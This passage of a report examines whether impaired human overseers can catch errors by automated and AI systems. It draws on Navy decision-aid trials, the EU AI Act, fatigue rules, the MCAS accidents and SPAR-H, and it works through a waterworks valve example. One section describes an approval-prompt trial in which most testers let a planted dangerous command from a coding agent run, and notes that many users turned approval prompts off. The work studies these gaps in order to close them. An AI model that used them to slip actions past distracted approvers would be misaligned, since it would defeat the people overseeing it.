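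*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes some of the errors this produced in early tests with experienced officers. The officers confused the numbers identifying different aircraft, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

The programme built a decision aid with several panels. Most helped officers recognise familiar patterns quickly, because that was how they usually assessed a situation. One panel, "basis for assessment", was for cases where the facts conflicted. It listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, any missing information, and what officers had to assume to accept the assessment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, and the captain could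 send a friendly aircraft to check. Officers could also use the panel to explore other explanations.

Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested an early version of the aid in a simulator. Each team worked through four crowded and ambiguous scenarios, two with the aid and two without it. With the aid, the teams identified more of the critical aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario, though not towards the end. They were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other to clarify basic facts. They gave as many warnings as they did without the aid, and were just as likely to point targeting radar at another craft, which can look like the start of an attack.

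These results support the aid as a whole, but they provide little information about the panel listing the evidence, because Morrison and colleagues did not have the resources to test the panels separately. Officers mostly used the panels that displayed an aircraft's movements and the planned responses. They did rate the evidence panel as a substantial help when information conflicted and they had time to read it, and they thought it would help to avoid attacks on friendly or neutral craft. Their expert opinion deserves some weight, but the published measures don't include a count of wrongful attacks. That omission matters because faster defensive action, which might have saved the Stark, would not have saved the airliner.

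The programme's last experiment could not have shown how much the evidence panel contributed either. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to compare eight teams that had both the aid and special training with eight that had neither, so even a large difference between the groups would not have isolated the panel's effect.

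There is still a good argument for showing contrary evidence. Putting the maintenance entry beside the sensor reading makes it harder to miss if stress has narrowed the operator's attention, and spares them from having to remember it. But an operator who always sees a reason for doubt might start refusing sound requests or learn to ignore that part of the screen, and the Navy's tests don't rule out either problem.

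### Studies that found no best format

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An AI system recommended settings, and people had up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after each one. For some tasks they saw only the recommended settings, and for others they also saw an explanation of which settings to change, presented as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

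With each of the three formats, people succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts, and reported better understanding than with no explanation. The researchers found no difference between the formats.

The egg study presented much the same information in three ways, while the icing studies changed the information itself: where the ice was, what to do about it, or how confident the system was. This difference could explain the apparent conflict between their results, if what an explanation contains matters more than whether it is a chart or a paragraph. In that case, a designer with limited time should first check that the sensor cleaning is on the screen.

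*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) varied when people saw advice from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In three experiments, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw the advice together with the photographs, only if they asked for it, or only if it contradicted the answer they had already given. Overall performance did not differ significantly among these arrangements in any of the experiments.

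The timing did change how people used the advice. They followed it more when they had asked for it, and less when it appeared after they had given a different answer. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also reject more correct advice. They see no single best way to present advice.

As in the alien-medicine experiment, the overall score stayed steady even though the kind of mistake changed. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A waterworks would be better off refusing three more sound requests for minor adjustments if it also caught three that would have left the town short of water.

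The best layout may also depend on the person. In Cau and Spano's reanalysis, people sometimes saw an explanation of the individual case and sometimes a summary of how the model worked in general. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the individual explanation made people who enjoy hard thinking more likely to copy the AI's answer, and those who don't less likely to. The finding is based on only 133 decisions and needs repeating. It also concerns a lasting trait, so it doesn't show how someone who normally enjoys hard thinking would respond when exhausted.

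None of the people in these three studies had a reason to be impaired, which may be why format seemed not to matter. A person with attention to spare can get the same facts from a chart, a list or a paragraph. Participants in the egg study didn't report a heavier workload when they had an explanation to read, so the task probably left them some spare attention. Because stress impairs working memory mainly under a heavy load, putting the sensor reading next to the cleaning time could help a stressed operator considerably, even if it made no difference to a calm one.

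That is a prediction, and the opposite is possible. A badly impaired overseer might not read the explanation in any format, so the layout would make no difference. A planted-error experiment that gave rested and sleep-deprived people the same facts in two layouts could settle this, but it would have to be large, because showing that a layout helps tired people more than rested people takes about four times as many participants as showing an equally large difference between two layouts.

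### Rewriting the valve request

Here is an explanation of about 120 words that the waterworks system might display at 3:40 a.m.:

> The monitoring system recommends closing the outlet valve on filter 4. The filter's cloudiness sensor has shown a sustained rise since 3:10 a.m., in a pattern that resembles one on 14 March, when an inspection found a damaged filter bed. A second assessment, based on how fast the same signal is changing, also indicates cloudy water. The system estimates an 87% likelihood that the water is cloudy. Closing the valve would keep inadequately filtered water out of the tank that supplies the town, but output would fall by a quarter and the tank could run low before the morning peak. Maintenance records show that a technician serviced the sensor at 2:05 a.m. A decision to approve or refuse is due by 3:50 a.m.

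The diagnosis may be wrong, but the rest of the text is accurate. However, the operator has to read almost to the end to find the sensor cleaning, and then work out alone that it could explain the reading. The second assessment sounds like independent support, although it uses the same sensor. The text doesn't mention the hand-held meter or what happens if nobody answers.

This version has 38 words:

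> The sensor reads cloudy. Should we close valve 4?  
> The sensor was cleaned at 2:05, so it may be detecting bubbles. Closing the valve could also run the tank low.  
> The hand meter at tap 4 can check the reading.  
> If you don't answer by 3:50, the valve will stay open and cloudy water could reach the town.

The evidence for its parts varies a good deal, and none of it comes from tired or injured operators reading a message like this one.

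| Part of the message | Reason to include it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading, then the action | Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice did particular harm as a command | Giving the situation and the action together, in this order |
| The recent cleaning | Navy officers valued a list of contrary evidence | Whether such a list, by itself, helps anyone catch errors |
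| The risk to the tank | The operator has to weigh one danger against the other | Whether this line improves the decision |
| The hand-held meter | Easy checks reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, and checklists reduced missed steps in surgery | Whether a tired operator would walk to the tap |
| The deadline and what follows | The operator needs to know that not answering is also a choice | Whether this line prompts a check or a hasty answer |

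The line about the meter has the best support, as long as the check can reveal the error. In a survey that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% of 386 airline pilots said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, although they can't see every surface where it forms. Rechecking the cloudiness sensor would be similarly unreliable, whereas the hand-held meter uses a fresh sample. The operator would still need to know how to take that sample without trapping air in it.

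The line stating the deadline is the part of the message most likely to backfire. Visible timers made people follow more bad advice in the alien-medicine experiment, so the message gives the time once and has no countdown. This is a guess about how to tell the operator the deadline without adding pressure. Leaving it out would be worse, because an operator who didn't know the deadline could still be at the tap when time ran out.

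The short message leaves out the 87% confidence figure, even though McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information helped pilots. The confidence information in their display kept changing, but the 87% doesn't account for the sensor's cleaning. The figure would be worth showing if engineers could make it fall whenever a technician had just serviced the sensor.

Once the operator enters a clear reading, the message should change to "Tap 4 is clear. The sensor may be wrong. Keep valve 4 open?" An operator who can't see the screen or use their hands needs a spoken version of the message and someone else to take the sample.

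A waterworks that compared the two messages in a trial would learn which worked better but not why, because they differ in more than length. The short one also describes the situation first, connects the cleaning with bubbles, names a check and omits the confidence figure. A more informative trial would add only one sentence to the long version: "Cleaning can leave bubbles that read as cloudiness; check tap 4 with the hand meter." If that sentence produced most of the benefit, designers could focus less on word counts and more on finding the right check for each kind of request.

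## What oversight rules assume about the overseer's condition

The European Union's AI Act and the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons both call for overseers to be trained, but neither limits how tired, frightened or injured they may be when they make a decision. US rules for nuclear plants and airlines do regulate tiredness, by limiting working hours and giving people a duty or a way to report that they are unfit to work.

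These texts show directly what the rules require, but any estimate of how well impaired overseers would perform under them is inferred from experiments on sleep loss, stress and injury.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and water supply. If the waterworks were in the EU and its filter system counted as a safety component, the system would be high-risk, even if an operator approved each request. Human involvement has no effect on the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission.

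Article 14 sets out what human oversight must achieve, mainly by placing duties on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to enable overseers to do five things. The right-hand column adds a way each could fail for an impaired valve operator.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How it could fail at the waterworks |
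|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | After hours at a quiet screen, the operator misses the leak at filter 2 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The operator knows about the bias but approves the forty-first request unread |
| Interpret the output correctly | The operator takes two assessments from one sensor for independent evidence |
| Disregard or override the output | The operator reads a clear water sample and closes the valve anyway |
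| Stop the system safely | The operator has burned hands and can't press the control |

Only the second requirement concerns the overseer's psychology, and it covers awareness, a kind of knowledge. Article 14 does not mention fatigue, stress, injury or working hours.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It doesn't mention fatigue or stress either, and the valve operator has the same competence, training and authority at 3:40 a.m. after 20 hours awake as at noon.

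A regulator could still read a duty to consider fatigue into these articles. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and a waterworks runs all night. Oversight measures must suit the "context of use", which could include night shifts, and "necessary support" could include a second operator or a break. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and a waterworks could argue that this covers its shift pattern. The reading that includes fatigue fits the purpose of Article 14 better, though a waterworks that trained its staff and had a working stop button could honestly believe that it had complied.

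Article 26 also leaves other legal duties in place, including those under the EU's 2003 Working Time Directive. The directive entitles most workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and limits the working week to 48 hours on average. These limits give many overseers some protection from exhaustion, but they exist to protect workers' health and safety and do not depend on whether the job involves judging an AI system's advice.

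Fatigue does appear in the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that come before the articles. The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition, and gives systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers as an example. So the ban would not stop a waterworks from using a fatigue detector, but nothing in Articles 14 and 26 specifically requires one. The recital does not list stress among its emotions or its examples of physical states, so it is less clear whether the ban would cover a device that inferred stress from an operator's pulse.

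The Act requires a second overseer for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. When the system matches someone to a record, for instance by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person makes it less likely that one lapse will decide the outcome, but both people could be tired from the same night shift.

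As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

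### Official guidance on human oversight

Guidance issued before those dates could tell deployers to consider fatigue, but so far it mostly doesn't. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply is still to come. European standards bodies are also writing technical standards, and systems that meet them will be presumed to comply with the law. These bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, including one that covers human oversight.

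A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a suitable interface, clear procedures, training for everyone who works with the system, and an assessment of what they have learned. It doesn't mention fatigue, stress or shift length.

AESIA's guide recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs to test whether people catch them. In its example, an AI system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose and the doctor has to notice and correct it. The guide restricts this mode to test environments because planting errors in live use could cause a real mistake. That precaution is reasonable with insulin, but a test on a weekday afternoon would reveal little about how the same doctor performs at the end of a night on call. A hospital could run the test at 4 a.m. in a test environment without putting patients at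 risk, though the guide doesn't suggest this.

AESIA also says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many actions. Following this advice could weaken oversight if people check less carefully as the number of approvals grows.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) comes closest to addressing the overseer's condition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that human operators are able to do the task. It warns that operators may not be in the right psychological or cognitive state to take control, especially when something unexpected happens, and recommends healthy working hours and enough time for review. But the EDPS states that it isn't interpreting the law, so the document creates no duty for a waterworks.

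EDPS also bases its advice on the four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues, but it replaces the third, self-control, with agency. Sterz and colleagues counted severe sleep deprivation as one way to lose self-control. EDPS explains agency as being able to override the system when appropriate. A manager could satisfy much of that condition by telling operators they may refuse requests, but an exhausted operator with that permission could still lack self-control in the original sense.

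Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that the valve operator has a stop button and a training certificate, but needs an experiment to measure how many wrong requests the operator catches. The result would apply to tired operators only if some of the people tested were tired.

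### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Soldiers who supervise weapons are among the overseers most likely to be exhausted, afraid or hurt. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

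The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Its drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop", as an article in War on the Rocks points out.

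The interface requirements are the most relevant to explanations. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version keeps the phrase "trained operators" and also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain. Scharre (2023) identifies the passage on explainability as new and connects it with the spread of deep learning systems, whose workings are often hard to understand.

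None of these interface requirements mentions fatigue, stress or injury. Training matters, and expertise may explain why the sonar operators maintained their accuracy through a sleepless night. But their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were wrong, and a display that a trained operator understands in a classroom may be much harder to use after a blow to the head.

The directive requires weapons to perform well "under realistic conditions", which gives testers some room to consider the operator's state. A realistic test of a weapon for night combat would arguably include operators who had been awake all day. The directive also lists human error among the possible causes of failure. But neither passage requires tests with tired operators, and a test could include realistic weather and enemy jamming while using well-rested operators. Other military rules partly address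 fatigue, as working-time law does in the EU. The US Air Force, for example, requires rest periods before its aircrews fly.

The policy could change. Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that the policy's definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) that Congress was considering its own rules.

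### Rules that limit hours and fatigue

In 2008 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a section on managing fatigue to 10 CFR Part 26, its fitness-for-duty rules. The section covers control-room operators and other staff whose work affects a plant's safety or security. The Federal Aviation Administration's 14 CFR Part 117, in effect since 2014, addresses fatigue among pilots on passenger airlines. It applies to cargo flights only if the airline chooses to follow it.

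| | Nuclear staff (Part 26, as adopted in 2008) | Passenger airline pilots (Part 117) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period of work | 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any 7 days | 9 to 14 hours on duty without relief pilots, depending on the start time and number of flights |
| Rest before work | 10 hours, or 8 at some shift changes | 10 hours, with a chance to sleep for 8 without interruption |
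| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | 30 hours in the previous 7 days |
| Reporting fatigue | Staff can declare themselves unfit, and the plant must then assess them | Pilots must state before each flight that they are fit |

The pilots' rule accounts for the body's daily rhythm, while the nuclear limits are the same at any hour. A pilot making one or two flights can be on duty for 14 hours after a 7 a.m. start, but only nine after a 3 a.m. start.

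Neither set of limits would necessarily stop the valve operator from working, because a limit on working hours can give people time to sleep but can't ensure that they do. If the operator got up at 7:40 a.m., stayed up all day and started their shift at midnight, by 3:40 a.m. they would have been awake for 20 hours but at work for less than four.

Both rules therefore add checks on the individual. A pilot who reports being too tired must not fly. At a nuclear plant, a supervisor must arrange a fatigue assessment if someone seems less alert than they should be, and the assessor must not conclude that the person is fit merely because their hours were within the limits. The nuclear provision is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the person noticing their own impairment. A pilot who has had several short nights could sincerely but wrongly declare themselves fit.

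A nuclear plant can waive the limits on working hours for a worker to prevent a safety problem if a supervisor first assesses the worker face to face. During a declared emergency, the limits don't apply at all. This may be unavoidable, since sending home the only people who understand the fault could be worse than keeping them on. But it means operators can lose their strongest protection against fatigue just when they are also likely to be under acute stress. Limits on hours don't address that stress, which can affect even a well-rested operator who has just heard a chlorine alarm.

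### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A safety assessment can make an assumption about people that no rule requires. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system called MCAS, which automatically adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

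When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, immediately counter it with the controls, and follow a procedure they knew from memory. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as less severe than it would have without that assumption.

A September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by making the tail move in a simulator, without simulating the failed sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a failed sensor. In the accidents, the crews also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They had to work out which warnings mattered while the aircraft kept pitching nose-down, and they did not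 respond as Boeing had assumed.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. The main ones were to:

- make Boeing reconsider its assessments of the 737 MAX, taking into account how all the possible alerts would affect pilots' responses, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary;
- apply the same review to other airliners whose makers had assumed an immediate and correct response;
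- develop better methods of testing such assumptions, with help from experts on human performance;
- develop standards for tools that help pilots see which failure indications are most important.

The assumption had some basis. The day before the first crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same fault and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Pilots could respond correctly, but Boeing's assessment depended on their doing so reliably. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had also assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

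The EDPS uses the 737 MAX to illustrate a poor division of work between people and machines, but the NTSB's criticism of the tests is more useful for explanation design. The accidents show the danger of testing a person's response to one fault in isolation. They are only indirect evidence about AI explanations, because MCAS acted on its own and did not give pilots advice or reasons, and they don't show the effects of fatigue.

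The waterworks' engineers could make the same mistake. If they test whether operators reject a wrong valve request, they should include everything else bubbles in the sensor would trigger, such as a cloudiness alarm and a second assessment based on the same reading. An operator who catches the error when the request appears alone might miss it among three alarms.

### People who approve an AI agent's commands

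Approval prompts also rely on the assumption that a person reads each request before allowing it. Anthropic's planted-command trial checked this with 1,053 paid testers who had signed up for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was being studied.

Only 13.6% of them refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

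The trial is strong evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a long series of approvals, but much weaker evidence about fatigue, because it did not measure how tired anyone was. A trial that gave some people a rest halfway through could help separate tiredness from habit. If those people caught more dangers after the rest, fatigue would be the more likely cause, because a learned habit would probably persist.

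Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command. If people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth, some of the fall could be due to which testers remained. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. That figure would help show whether those who caught the planted command were attentive or just refused more often.

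It is hard to predict how the result would change in real work. The testers may have been careless because none of their own projects were at risk, but they may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. An independent trial with people's own projects would be more convincing than one that a company used to justify changing its product.

Data from ordinary use suggests that people don't approve everything automatically. Users rejected only 3% of single prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Some of that difference must come from the kind of decision. Users may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught a danger. Still, the figures fit the earlier finding that a dull, repetitive task is harder to attend to than an engaging one, so users may think more about one decision on a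 plan than about fifty decisions on its steps.

Many users had also stopped seeing some prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off. Users can't catch a dangerous command from a prompt they never see, however alert they are.

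Even with the automated check, oversight still depends partly on an alert person. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In both cases, someone who may have paid little attention for hours has to judge something unusual or important.

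### Putting a number on the overseer's condition

SPAR-H is one of the simplest methods nuclear safety engineers have for estimating how often people will make mistakes. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and described it in a 2005 report, NUREG/CR-6883. The method starts with a 1% chance of error for diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong, and a 0.1% chance for carrying out an action. An analyst then rates eight factors, such as stress, training and the time available, and multiplies the starting figure accordingly.

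Three of the factors apply directly to the valve operator:

- High stress doubles the chance of a diagnosis error. Extreme stress multiplies it by five.
- Degraded fitness multiplies it by five. The method gives fatigue from long duty hours as an example, and it treats someone too ill or injured to do the task as certain to fail.
- A poor display multiplies it by ten. A display that lacks essential information or misleads the operator multiplies it by 50, while a good one halves it.

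If all three of the first figures apply, the combined multiplier is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100. Multiplying 1% by 100 gives 100%, which would mean that the operator always fails. SPAR-H has a correction for cases where three or more factors make things worse, which keeps the result below 100%:

chance of error = (starting chance × multiplier) ÷ (starting chance × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

For the valve operator, this is (0.01 × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 50%.

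| Operator and display | Multiplier | Chance of a diagnosis error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 1 | 1% |
| High stress only | 2 | 2% |
| Degraded fitness only | 5 | 5% |
| Poor display only | 10 | 10% |
| High stress and degraded fitness | 10 | 10% |
| High stress and poor display | 20 | 20% |
| All three | 100 | 50% after the correction |
| High stress and degraded fitness, with a good display | 5 | 5% |

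Suppose ten of the waterworks' 200 monthly requests are wrong. The operator would miss about one every ten months at a 1% error rate, but five a month at 50%. An assessment that assumed the 1% rate for a night shift when the actual rate was 50% would underestimate the misses by a factor of 50.

By this calculation, the display also matters more than the operator's fatigue. Replacing the poor display with an ordinary one would reduce the error rate from 50% to 10%, while replacing the tired operator with a rested one would reduce it only to 20%. But this conclusion depends on the multipliers, which are based largely on expert judgement and comparisons with older methods. None came from measuring how often tired operators misjudge AI recommendations. A multiplier above one can only raise the predicted error rate, yet in the Berlin experiment, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours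 followed a wrong diagnosis less often than they did by day.

The correction can also make fatigue appear to improve the operator's judgement. If the display is misleading and the operator is under high stress, the multiplier is 50 × 2 = 100. The correction doesn't apply because only two factors are making things worse, so the calculated chance of error is 100%. If the operator is also tired, the multiplier rises to 500, but the correction now applies and the calculated chance of error falls to about 83%.

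So the 50% is not a forecast. SPAR-H is more useful here because it requires analysts to record the operator's condition. They can still choose "nominal" for every factor, and the method's instructions are to choose it when fitness isn't an important influence on the task. But a reviewer can see that choice and question whether it holds for a night shift.

### Which mechanisms assume an alert overseer

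| Mechanism | Does it assume an alert overseer? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assessment of MCAS | Yes, explicitly | It relied on an immediate and correct response from pilots |
| SPAR-H with a nominal fitness rating | Yes, explicitly | The analyst records the rating |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Yes, silently | They require training, authority and awareness of bias, but set no test of fitness |
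| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, silently | Its interface has to be clear to trained operators |
| Approval prompts | Yes, silently | The agent treats a click as a decision |
| 10 CFR Part 26 and 14 CFR Part 117 | No, as far as fatigue is concerned | They limit hours and provide for people who are too tired to work |

Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond was wrong, but because Boeing had recorded it, the NTSB could compare it with the simulator tests and with what happened in the two cockpits. An assessment that only lists "human approval" as a safeguard can't be checked this way. The waterworks could instead write that a night operator who has been awake for up to 20 hours will catch nine out of ten wrong valve requests within ten minutes. Its engineers could then test this by planting wrong requests in a simulator at 3:40 a.m. and counting how many the operators catch.

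## Safeguards for when the overseer cannot judge well

Suppose the waterworks runs that test, and its night operators catch only six in ten wrong valve requests. The waterworks could try to detect which operators are impaired and ask less of them. It could also add safeguards that work even if nobody notices the impairment, such as a default action or a second reviewer. Sensors can help decide who should start a shift, but they are too inaccurate to judge whether an operator is fit to answer a particular request.

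Most of the evidence comes from air ambulance crews, volunteers supervising a simulated autopilot, and people searching images for rare targets. Applying it to impaired people who oversee AI systems is an inference.

### Sensing fatigue and stress

The best-tested method is a short reaction test. At PHI Health, a US air ambulance company, crews took a three-minute version of the psychomotor vigilance test on a tablet. *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 95,493 results. Crew members failed if they made 12 or more errors, either slow responses or taps before the signal appeared. At the start of a shift, they also reported how long they had slept.

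| Sleep in the past 24 hours | Tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 hours | 951 | 4.5% |
| 4 to 7 hours | 26,323 | 2.4% |
| 7 to 9 hours | 27,340 | 1.5% |
| More than 9 hours | 2,333 | 2.3% |

People failed the test three times as often after less than four hours' sleep as after seven to nine, so it does respond to sleep loss. But even after less than four hours, they passed more than 95% of the time. Some of them may have been fit to work, but the study can't show how many because it didn't compare test results with mistakes on the job.

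The pass mark is also lenient. Mollicone and colleagues note that people typically make 8 to 11 errors after more than 16 hours awake, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04%. All of those scores count as passes, so the valve operator could well pass after 20 hours awake. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the test.

Timing is another difficulty. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* notes that controllers can't take a test lasting several minutes during live traffic without neglecting the traffic. A three-minute test would take almost a third of the time available to the valve operator. The waterworks could test people at midnight instead, but a pass then is weak evidence that they would still pass at 3:40 a.m.

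A wrist-worn sleep tracker takes up none of the operator's time. It estimates when the operator slept, and a fatigue model combines those times with the work schedule and the body's daily rhythm. According to *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables*, such models predict fatigue with moderate success, but they rely on group averages, so they can't predict how tired a particular operator will be. They also don't account for the operator's task.

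The tracker may also be wrong. *Validation and Feasibility of a Consumer-Grade Wearable Sleep Monitoring Device* (Lim, Aloweni and colleagues, 2026) compared a consumer watch with a validated tracker, but only five nurses wore both, too few to establish how accurate the watch is for shift workers. Even so, a tracker could alert a supervisor that the operator has been awake since 7:40 a.m., which is useful because people are poor judges of their own impairment.

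Stress is harder to detect. A wrist sensor can pick up an operator's racing pulse after a chlorine alarm, but hurrying to the sampling tap also raises the pulse, so the sensor could falsely indicate stress. It could also miss the later part of a real stress response, because the pulse settles before cortisol does.

Eye tracking could work while the person oversees the system. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers had to approve or reject its changes to altitude, speed, heading and wing flaps, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

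During longer waits, people moved their eyes less and held each gaze for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer. A sensor might therefore distinguish mind-wandering from growing drowsiness. This would help because a sound might regain the attention of an operator whose mind is wandering, but a drowsy operator needs rest.

Prediction was much less successful. The researchers tried to predict whether the person would respond quickly or slowly from eye movements in the seconds before each change. They were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 that researchers also use for metacognitive sensitivity. At 56% accuracy, a system would misjudge the operator on 44 of every 100 requests. It would also be predicting speed, which matters less to an overseer than whether the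 answer is right.

### Adapting the system to the overseer

A system that detected impairment could send fewer requests, simplify the display or slow the pace. Fewer requests would mean fewer routine approvals, which can become a habit. But Ficarella and colleagues found that people responded more slowly after longer waits. The difference between the shortest and longest waits was only about a quarter of a second, with no clear loss of accuracy. That delay would hardly matter in a ten-minute decision, but the finding is still a reason not to leave a tired operator watching a quiet screen for an hour. Grouping minor requests into one review and giving the operator something else to do between reviews might avoid both problems.

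A simpler display would give the operator less to hold in mind. Slowing the pace would relieve time pressure only if the system sets the deadline, but the flow of water sets the deadline for valve 4.

False readings are a serious problem for any such system. Suppose one operator in ten is impaired, and a sensor classifies 80% of people correctly, whether or not they are impaired. Out of 100 operators, it would flag 8 of the 10 who are impaired and 18 of the 90 who are not, so most of its warnings would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a warning leads only to a short break or a call from a colleague, but it would be much worse if the system took away the operator's authority to refuse a request.

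Sensors also threaten privacy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends measuring how carefully people review an AI agent's actions, but acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also game the measure. If a manager tracks review times, an operator could leave each request open for a minute while looking at something else. An employer could reduce these risks by withholding the raw data from managers and using it only to arrange breaks and cover.

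Workers who expect to lose pay or status will try to hide their fatigue, for example by leaving the tracker at home. PHI Health lets crew members take themselves off duty without penalty, which removes one reason to hide it. The company also planned to replace any crew member who failed a test, or to take the base out of service while that person rested. It expected little disruption, since about 2% of tests were failed. The published results predate this policy, so they don't show whether it prevented any accidents.

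A changing display can itself cause trouble. An operator who has learned where the tap reading appears will have to search for it if the layout changes at 3:40 a.m. Designers could avoid this by adjusting only the number and timing of requests. Or they could give everyone the simple display all the time, with more detail available to those who want it. Rested operators would probably lose little, and the display wouldn't depend on a sensor being right.

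### Safe defaults and delay

A default is what the system does if nobody answers. For many AI agent actions, a sensible default is to do nothing. If a coding agent asks to delete a database and its user has fallen asleep, the agent should not delete it.

Doing nothing is unsafe when inaction causes the harm, and stopping is unsafe when people depend on the process. The valve request has both problems. Suppose the waterworks rates contaminated water as 100 points of harm and an unnecessary closure as 20. Closing is then the better default if

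chance of cloudy water × 100 > chance of clear water × 20

which is true whenever the chance of cloudy water is above about 17%. If the tank is already nearly empty and an unnecessary closure would cause 300 points of harm, that chance has to be above 75%. The right default can therefore change during a single night, and a rule such as "when in doubt, shut it down" would sometimes be wrong. Halving the flow until someone takes a sample might be safer than either extreme.

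Defaults also do not protect against bad answers. If a concussed operator approves the request without understanding it, the default never takes effect because the system has received an answer.

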